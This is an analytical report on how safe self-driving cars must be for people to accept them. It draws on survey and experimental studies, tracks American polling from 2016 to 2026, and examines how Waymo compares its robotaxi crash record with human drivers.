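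The regression results from the survey of 896 people show a similar pattern. At the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, people who rated their own driving above the threshold had a little over half the odds other respondents had of accepting a self-driving car at that threshold, and only a seventh to a fifth of the odds of accepting a human driver. So people's opinion of their own driving predicted what they wanted from other humans much better than what they wanted from a machine. In the larger survey, it didn't clearly predict one better than the other.

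A few people, by contrast, would accept almost any self-driving car. In the percentile survey, 19 respondents would have ridden in one that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, while only one would have accepted a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suggest these were enthusiasts who would ride in a self-driving car regardless of its safety record.

### Safety thresholds in China and South Korea

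The most widely quoted threshold is that self-driving cars need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75–80% fewer deaths. It comes from a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin by Liu, Yang and Xu, which the Society for Risk Analysis publicised under the headline *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). The researchers worked out the figure by comparing two groups, and no participant named it directly.

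Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed their answers alongside those from Tianjin. Participants rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". One randomly assigned group rated the risks for human-driven cars and the other for self-driving cars. For each group, the researchers estimated how the share of people accepting a risk fell as the risk rose, and found the level that half would accept.

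| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to half, human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual, all roads | 85 | 188 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives 4.5 for South Korea and 4.2 for China. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the ratios for deaths were 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The average ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and for crashes that only damaged property (3.5 in both countries). The figures range quite widely, from 2.4 to 5.5, though Liu and colleagues call them convergent.

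The last row is a good reason not to take the answers literally. Half of the Koreans asked about human-driven cars wouldn't accept even an eighth of the risk on their country's roads, and half of the Chinese respondents wouldn't accept even about a ninetieth. Yet people in both countries use the roads. As Liu and colleagues point out, people tolerate more risk than they say is acceptable because they need to travel, and the same could happen with driverless cars.

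The ratio also depends on how strongly people react to small numbers. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points each time the risk becomes ten times higher, and is 13 points lower for self-driving cars at any given risk. The ratio is then 10 to the power of 13/20, or about 4.5. If people paid closer attention to the numbers and acceptance fell by 40 points per tenfold increase, the same 13-point gap would give a ratio of only 2.1. Most people find it hard to tell one death in 100,000 from one in a million, which would tend to inflate the ratio.

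#### Cars described as equally safe

In three further studies, Liu and colleagues asked participants to imagine taking a taxi and told them how safe the driver was. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving car, both with "the average safety performance of all human drivers". A later Korean group read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 10, which the table shows after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

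| Average rating | China: human | China: self-driving, equally safe | Korea: human | Korea: self-driving, equally safe | Korea: self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the driving | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Fear and dread | 4.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | not asked | not asked | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

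People trusted the equally safe self-driving taxi less, feared it more and found its risk less acceptable. Statistical analysis suggested that lower trust explained the difference in how acceptable people found the risk, while fear explained more of the difference in willingness to ride.

The trust scores suggest that this apparent double standard arises partly because some participants didn't believe the description. Someone who reads that a self-driving car is as safe as an average driver, and then gives its driving a lower score, may think that nobody could know that yet. She would be doubting the evidence rather than demanding more safety from the car, and that is perhaps an easier problem to fix.

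Liu and colleagues say the last column confirms the four-to-five-times threshold, because the safer self-driving taxi scored about as well as the human one on everything except fear. But participants did not rate a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might have scored just as well. The gap in willingness to ride was about half a point, with a margin of error of about 0.8, so a substantial reluctance could remain. The participants were mostly students, who may be more open to new technology than older people.

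The American and Asian research gives good evidence that many people want driverless cars to be clearly safer than the average driver, since the result appears in three countries and with several types of question. It does not establish a single number that the cars have to reach, so the four-to-five-times figure is better known than the evidence justifies.

### Blame for the same crash

In an experiment by Liu, Du and Xu, people judged crashes involving driverless cars to be more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes involving conventional cars. If people react this way to real crashes, it would take fewer driverless-car crashes than conventional ones to provoke the same public reaction.

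Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found what looks like the opposite in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their hypothetical crashes, a car killed a pedestrian while a primary and a secondary driver shared control. One could be a human and the other a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

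*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that participants held the driver mainly responsible for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid.

These results don't contradict those of Liu, Du and Xu, because the studies asked different questions about different cars. Awad and colleagues asked how to divide blame between two drivers, while Liu, Du and Xu asked how bad the crash was. A person can blame a driver for not watching the road and still find a car that needs such close watching unacceptable. Liu and colleagues cite Awad's paper as a claim that people treat the risks of human and machine drivers equally, but blaming someone for a mistake is different from accepting a risk.

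A car in which a human and a machine share the driving is closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi. A robotaxi has no human driver to take the larger share of the blame when it hits somebody, so we can't assume that people would be lenient towards the machine. They might blame the company more, or feel that nobody is responsible, which could be worse for public trust.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan argues that the public may react too weakly to machine faults when a driver and a car share control, so regulators may need to step in. Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff worked on both this research and the study of safety thresholds, in which they worry that people will demand too much safety. Both concerns could be justified, the first for driver assistance and the second for driverless cars.

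People don't always hold machines to a stricter standard. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* examined when people think a car should swerve and endanger one person to protect others. People who imagined being the pedestrians in the car's path accepted a human driver swerving towards another pedestrian only if at least three people were in danger, while two were enough from every other viewpoint. For self-driving cars, people agreed from all viewpoints that the car should endanger as few people as possible. Because these judgements concern what a car should do in an emergency, they are little guide to how often people would tolerate emergencies happening.

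#### When a safety device causes harm

Advertising driverless cars as safe may make people angrier when they crash. Shariff and colleagues cite research on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. In one experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. In another, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

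From this and their own results, Shariff and colleagues conclude that companies might do better to talk about convenience. Their three studies didn't test this, because no participants read an advertisement. Rafe and Das also say the paper traces people's safety demands to moral outrage at harm caused by machines, but the studies tested only algorithm aversion and the better-than-average belief.

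Talking less about safety also has a drawback. If most people wrongly think a driverless car is more dangerous than an average driver, they need better safety information, even if it doesn't sell many rides.

### Whether it is reasonable to demand more than parity

People have good reason to want driverless cars to be considerably safer than the average driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver who switches to a car that only matches the average takes on more risk. Waymo (2022) has used its own stricter benchmark, a simulated human who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would rather compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the situation.

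Another reason to want a large safety margin is that a measured crash rate can be wrong. According to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, Koopman has argued for cars that are perhaps ten times as safe as the average human driver, because tests and simulations can't include every strange thing that happens on the road.

Large improvements are also much easier to verify. Suppose driverless cars have 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 10. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, chance would produce a result that low only about 3 times in 1,000. Verifying a 10% improvement at the usual statistical standard would require a distance over which humans would have about 384 serious crashes. Verifying a 10% reduction in deaths could take billions of miles. People who demand a large measured improvement may only want to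 be confident that the cars are safer at all.

Driverless cars can also fail together in a way human drivers rarely do. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut that put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing a dark junction, and the requests came in faster than the staff could handle them. Several cars got stuck at the same junctions. Nobody was hurt, and Slotkin presents this as an example of people overreacting to machines. But it also shows that one weakness can affect a whole fleet at once. A different weakness could be more dangerous, and average crash rates from ordinary days barely measure that risk.

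Control and consent matter too. A nervous driver can slow down or stay at home when it snows, while a robotaxi passenger mostly has to trust the company's judgement. It may also be harder to work out who should pay for a crash when there is no driver. Pedestrians and cyclists face the risk without choosing it or getting a ride in return, but they never chose to share the road with human drivers either. They benefit straight away if a driverless car replaces a more dangerous driver.

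#### The cost of waiting

The argument against a high safety standard is that people will die in crashes while we wait for self-driving cars to meet it. According to Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Some of the benefit would come from crashes avoided by the first cars, and some from faster improvement as the cars gain experience on the road.

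The immediate benefit of a 10% improvement is fairly small. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, so cars that were 10% safer would save about 3,700 lives a year if they did all the driving and 370 if they did a tenth of it. The larger totals depend heavily on how quickly the cars spread and improve. Allowing them on the road saves no lives if people refuse to ride in them. Liu and colleagues add that introducing the cars early could backfire, because frequent crashes might put people off them for years.

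People who argue for introducing driverless cars quickly also tend to assume that the cars will prevent nearly every crash in which a human made a mistake. Shariff and colleagues explain that although human error is commonly said to cause 94% of crashes, removing the human wouldn't necessarily prevent that many, because other causes may have contributed and new technology can cause new kinds of crashes.

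Slotkin argues that people demand near-perfect self-driving cars because they compare the cars with an idealised version of themselves. The evidence only partly supports this. Many drivers really are safer than average, and people who learned that most drivers think they are better than average still wanted about the same level of safety from self-driving cars. Correcting people's view of their own driving therefore probably wouldn't make them much keener on the cars.

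Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the decision to allow driverless cars with the decision to ride in one. A regulator has to consider everyone on the road, and could reasonably allow a car that is 10% safer than the average driver if the evidence is good enough and the people who use it are not mostly the safest drivers. An individual only has to decide whether the car is safer than the driver it would replace on that trip. A careful driver might be safer than the car at noon, but not after three drinks. A high personal threshold is therefore a poor argument for a ban, although most of the drivers Nees surveyed set a similar standard for both decisions.

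The dispute matters most for a car that is only slightly safer than average. Cars that prevented 80% of serious crashes would save many lives and be safer than most careful drivers, and Waymo reports a larger reduction than that for its robotaxis. For cars that safe, it matters more whether people have heard about the crash record and believe it.

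## Changes in American opinion since 2016 compared with the crash record

Gallup asked Americans to compare driverless cars with human drivers in 2018 and again in 2025, using the same question, and they rated driverless cars lower in 2025. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company says they were involved in about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would have been. Other polls show a less clear decline, and some show a small recovery since 2023, but none shows confidence rising nearly as much as Waymo's crash record would suggest.

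### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Wording alone can shift these answers by 20 points or more, so the best evidence of a change in opinion comes from questions asked the same way each time. Gallup asked which mix of vehicles would make US roads safest.

| Safest mix | 2018 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All human-operated | 29% | 36% |
| Mostly human-operated | 18% | 22% |
| Mostly driverless | 10% | 6% |
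| All driverless | 18% | 13% |

In both years, about a quarter chose an equal mix or had no opinion, so the net shift was from driverless cars to human drivers. The lead for human drivers grew from 19 points to 39. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as it usually does, the 11-point rise in the human share is well outside the margin of error of 4 or 5 points. The 5-point fall in the share choosing "all driverless" is only just outside its own margin of error.

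People turned against driverless cars even as more of them expected the cars to become common soon. James reports that the share expecting them to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, while the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. One possible explanation is that Gallup's question doesn't specify a date. In 2018 many people may have pictured a finished future technology, and by 2025 more may have pictured the cars they had seen in the news.

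*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports a similar trend, based on a yearly survey of about 2,000 people from a probability panel. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. Between 2019 and 2025, these drivers became less trusting that Level 4 and 5 technology would make a crash less likely, and less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis, buses and private cars. Their trust in Level 2 driver assistance rose, as did their comfort with fully automated trains and subways, so they had not become warier of all automation.

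The survey also asked the same 316 drivers twice, once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. The groups in the published table add up to 111 drivers who moved to a lower level, 74 who moved to a higher one and 131 who chose the same level. If answers had only varied at random around a stable opinion, about as many drivers should have moved up as down, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 316 may not represent all drivers, but the result shows individuals changing their minds, which surveys of separate samples can't show.

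YouGov's series starts later and has moved slightly in the cars' favour.

| Share of US adult citizens | Sept 2023 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | Sept 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about driverless cars | 76% | 70% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 68% | 65% | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| Oppose driverless taxis locally | 56% | 54% | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| Expect more deaths and injuries | 38% | – | 34% | 42% | 34% |
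| Expect fewer deaths and injuries | 17% | – | 18% | 16% | 21% |

The share of Americans who would feel unsafe as a passenger fell by 7 points after YouGov's first poll, with a margin of error of about 5. YouGov described Americans as warming to the cars in December 2024, but worry was almost back to its starting level by September 2025, before falling again by May 2026. The last two columns alone would suggest that opinion was improving quickly. The share calling a car driven by an average person safer than a driverless one barely changed, from 68% in March 2025 to 65% in May 2026.

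#### Polls that look like a series but aren't

Morning Consult's two polls can't show a trend because the firm asked different questions. In February 2016, 32% of voters said self-driving cars were safe and 43% said they weren't. In the September 2017 poll that Graham reported, the firm asked for a comparison with the average human driver, and 22% answered "safer", 18% saw no difference and 26% had no opinion. Confidence seems to have fallen if we compare the 32% with the 22%, but it seems to have risen if we add the 18% who saw no difference, which gives 40%.

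Pew's questions about riding in a driverless car look more like a series. The share who would not ride in one was 50% in 2014 and 56% in May 2017, according to The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*, and 63% in November 2021. However, Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* says the 2017 and 2021 figures are not directly comparable because the wording changed. The 71% whom Bishop reports as uncomfortable in February 2026 were answering a different question.

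Pew also asked how widespread use of driverless cars would affect road deaths and injuries. In 2017, 39% expected fewer and 30% expected more. In late 2021, the figures were 39% and 27%. YouGov's first poll, in September 2023, found almost the reverse, with 17% expecting fewer and 38% expecting more. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and Pew apparently did not, but this does not explain most of the gap, because excluding the unsure changes YouGov's figures to 24% and 54%. Differences between the panels might explain the rest, or opinion may have soured between the two polls. AAA's yearly question gives some support to the second explanation.

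### AAA's question about fear

AAA has asked American drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | Just over 70% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The best-known change is the rise in fear of driverless cars in early 2018. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, linked it to several high-profile crashes, two of them fatal. A 10-point rise would be well outside the margin of error for samples of about 1,000, and it happened within a few months, so the crashes are a plausible cause. The effect seems to have lasted, since fear was still above 70% a year later, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

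But fear had fallen by even more during 2017, by 15 points. Fortune (2017) reported the 78% at the start of that year as unchanged from 2016, when Automotive Fleet had reported three in four. By January 2018, AAA estimated that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year before (Korosec, 2018). So even after the crashes, slightly fewer drivers were afraid than in early 2017. Since the 2017 fall had no obvious reason, the later 10-point rise could probably have happened without the crashes, and nobody surveyed a comparison group who had missed the news.

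CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that the biggest rise came later, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. This matches the apparent worsening of opinion between Pew's and YouGov's polls. CarList links the rise to Tesla and its Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. That is plausible because many people confuse driver assistance with self-driving technology. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision.

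In 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car, according to KQAK's *AAA*. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* notes that the 13% was a small improvement on 9% the year before. Fear was lower than in 2016. This may be consistent with Gallup's result, despite appearing to contradict it, because a person can become less frightened of a car without coming to think that it drives better than people do. The large "unsure" group is another reason to compare the years cautiously. If the earliest surveys made that answer less prominent, some of the fall in fear since 2019 comes from how the question was asked.

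### Signs of more openness in 2026

*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), published by Scripps News in October, reports that Americans may be warming up to self-driving cars. The headline is about willingness to use robotaxis, so it isn't evidence that more people think the cars drive better than humans, and it can't be added to Gallup's or AAA's trend.

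Willingness to ride seems to have risen a little. In YouGov's polls, the share who had ridden in a driverless car or would want to rose from 32% in September 2025 to 36% in May 2026, though a change that small could be chance. YouGov also tracks companies' reputations, and its *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 more Americans would consider using Waymo, while Americans' general impression of it got worse. Both can happen as the service reaches more cities, because some people who had no reason to think about it start to consider a ride, while others start to find the cars annoying.

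### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. There were also 93% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

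Waymo counts the crashes its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. It then multiplies a human crash rate by its own mileage to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Carscoops gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. If that is 82% of the human total, human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185.

Chance adds little uncertainty to a count of 185 crashes. The 95% range is roughly 158 to 212, which corresponds to a reduction of between 79% and 85%. Any serious error would have to come from the estimate for human drivers.

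#### Matching the roads and the crashes

Human drivers crash far more often per mile on busy city streets than on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians. Comparing a city robotaxi's crash rate with the national average for human drivers would therefore make the robotaxi look less safe than it is. Waymo instead uses human crash data from the areas where it operates and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

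The crashes have to match as well. Waymo compares injury crashes with injury crashes, and it counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose 100 cars drive a million miles each and have 100 crashes in total, every one between two of them. That is one crash per million miles, but two vehicles in crashes per million miles. Since Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, the fair human figure is two.

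These choices matter a lot. The human estimate of 1,025 injury crashes in 271 million miles is 3.8 per million miles. Carscoops reports a national figure of more than 15,000 police-reported crashes of every kind a day. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is only about 1.7 per million miles. Counting vehicles rather than crashes explains part of the difference, and busy city streets presumably explain most of the rest, but a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the human estimate is too high.

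Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high for its cars to be no safer than human drivers. If the true human rate were half the estimate, the cars' crash rate would be 64% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

Carscoops reports that police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, whereas robotaxi companies must report even very minor crashes. It concludes that robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures suggest. If Waymo's crash rate for human drivers included only police-reported crashes, adding the unreported ones would raise the reduction from 82% to about 88%. If the rate already included an estimate of unreported crashes, the reduction would stay at 82%, and removing that estimate would lower it to about 74%.

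Some differences remain even when the roads are well matched. Waymo's fleet is fairly new and well maintained, while the human average includes old cars with worse brakes and airbags. The reduction would also be smaller if Waymo were compared with a careful driver instead of the average one.

#### Who checked it, and which cars it covers

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. Outsiders can check many of its crashes against the reports that companies must file with federal regulators, but they depend more on Waymo for the mileage and for the details of the estimate for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over an earlier 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Claims data doesn't depend on Waymo's definition of a crash, but Waymo researchers worked on that study,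 so it wasn't fully independent.

The record also covers only one company, Waymo, whose cars use different sensors and software from Tesla's, so it isn't evidence about the safety of Tesla's cars. It covers five cities, although Waymo was operating in 15 by November 2026, and it is weaker evidence about freeways and places with snow. YouGov's question about "a driverless car" covers every company's cars, so a person who answers that one is less safe than an average driver isn't necessarily wrong about Waymo.

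#### Why deaths say less

People might reasonably care more about deaths than about injury crashes, but driverless cars have driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Nearly 40,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in 2024, according to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*. Over 3.3 trillion miles, that is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about 3.3 deaths.

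So few deaths are expected over that distance that the count depends heavily on chance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as average, there would still be about a 4% chance of no deaths. Two deaths would be compatible with a true death rate anywhere from 93% below average to more than twice the average. The national rate is also a poor comparison, because many deaths happen at high speed on rural roads where robotaxis don't operate.

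Even if Waymo's cars prevented 80% of deaths, there would be nearly a 50% chance of at least one death in 271 million miles. A single fatal crash would therefore be weak evidence that the cars are dangerous, but it would probably get more attention than all 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided.

### Why opinion has not followed the record

Timing partly explains why opinion does not match the crash record. Waymo's figures through September 2025 covered 127 million miles, so more than half of the 271 million miles came later, when Gallup had already begun or finished asking its question. Opinion in 2025 therefore could not be expected to reflect the full record. Gallup's respondents in 2018 had practically no driverless record to judge by, so the fall between 2018 and 2025 still needs explaining.

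#### Crash news

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that people have lost confidence because they often see coverage of robotaxis driving badly. Its examples include cars passing stopped school buses, driving through active police scenes and making illegal U-turns. Drivers in its 2025 survey worried most about malfunctions. For Level 5 cars, 81% were very or extremely concerned about them, compared with 47% for Level 2 cars.

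Crash coverage is also lopsided. Carscoops points out that any robotaxi crash is big news, while thousands of human crashes a day are not. If Waymo doubles its mileage at the same crash rate, journalists will have twice as many crashes to report, even though each trip is as safe as before. People who judge safety by the number of stories could then grow more worried. Waymo has released videos of its cars avoiding collisions with people, including a pedestrian who ran out from behind a parked car, though a company will naturally pick flattering clips.

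The timing of crashes partly supports this explanation. The crashes of early 2018 fit it best, although neither of the fatal ones involved a driverless car. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had an operator behind the wheel, and the other fatal crash involved a Tesla using driver assistance.

The worst crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise fits less well. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. YouGov had polled Americans three weeks earlier, and in its next poll, 14 months later, they were less worried about driverless cars. If the crash alarmed people, the alarm had passed by then.

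The events of November 2026 can't explain any of these trends, because they came after the latest poll in each series. Waymo said the incident that led to California's freeway ban caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The next polls may show whether this kind of news affects public opinion when nobody gets hurt.

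Crash news also does not easily explain why trust in driver assistance rose. Journalists have covered fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot for years, yet drivers in the AAA Foundation survey trusted Level 2 systems more in 2025 than in 2019. Many of them had probably come to own a car with these features, and everyday experience, which few people have with robotaxis, may outweigh news.

In Pew's 2021 survey, 54% of people who had heard a lot about driverless cars wanted to ride in one, compared with 32% of those who had heard a little. Enthusiasts follow the subject more closely, so this doesn't show that the coverage made people keener, though one might expect the opposite pattern if most news put people off.

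#### Not knowing the record

Many Americans don't seem to know that the cars have improved. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, only 38% thought driverless cars were safer than five years earlier, while 22% thought they were less safe and 22% weren't sure. When YouGov listed possible advantages of a driverless taxi over one with a human driver, just 17% picked "fewer accidents", up from 12% in September 2025, while 45% picked not having to tip.

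JD Power's confidence index didn't change between 2024 and 2026, even though more people could correctly identify full automation. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* takes this to mean that familiarity isn't enough to raise confidence. That is true of familiarity with definitions, but people can know what a driverless car is without knowing how often one crashes.

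People also support rules that largely exist already. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll by a group called Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, between 80% and 83% of people in Austin, Dallas and Houston wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies. Federal regulators have required crash reports from these companies since 2021. Respondents may know this, but their support for the rule suggests that the reports have done little to reassure them. Only 36% in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the cars safe.

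#### Distrust of company figures

Others may have heard the claim and not believed it. In Pew's 2021 survey, 87% wanted driverless cars tested to a higher standard than regular ones, and 71% said mandatory accident reports would make the cars more acceptable. Kaufman and colleagues found that trust in technology companies was among the best predictors of young adults' trust in the cars. These findings don't measure whether people believe a company's crash statistics, so they are only indirect evidence of distrust.

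Such distrust would have some basis. After the San Francisco crash, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators. Waymo is a different company, but someone who remembers that episode could reasonably want evidence of its safety beyond its own press releases.

For some people, safety isn't the deciding issue. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans, 53% said they were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and 42% would still refuse if the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. The shares who ruled it out altogether were 26% and 22% respectively. Perfect safety reduced refusals by 11 points if those groups are included in the first figures, or by 15 if they are separate. Some respondents may have been unable to imagine a completely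 safe car, and others may object to the loss of drivers' jobs.

### What happens when people are told how safe the cars are

An experiment can separate these explanations better than a trend can. The nearest equivalent to telling people about Waymo's record is Liu and colleagues' Korean study of imaginary taxis, which included a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Such a taxi would have 80% fewer crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. Raising the self-driving taxi's safety from average to that level improved the ratings for trust, fear and willingness to ride by about one point out of ten each.

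That is a worthwhile change, but it left people more afraid of the self-driving taxi than of an average human driver. Waymo's figures might affect the public less, because the participants read the safety level stated as fact, not as a company's claim, and saw no crash stories alongside it. The researchers also recruited the two groups at different times instead of dividing one group at random. Participants gave their ratings straight away, so the study can't show whether the effect would last a week.

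Evidence on crash news is weaker because it comes from real events. AAA's 10-point rise in fear is the clearest estimate of an effect, and most of that rise remained a year later. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, separate surveys before and after the Uber crash found no fall in the share of walkers and cyclists who felt safe around the test cars, even though more than a third said the crash had made them more negative. People's own accounts of how much a news story changed their minds may therefore be unreliable.

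A better test would show a random third of a sample Waymo's crash figures under the company's name, another third the same figures from an independent body, and the rest no figures. If both groups shown the figures became equally more favourable, the main problem would be ignorance, whereas a change only in the group shown the independent version would point to distrust. Asking everyone again six months later, after more news stories about robotaxis, would show how much of the change lasted.
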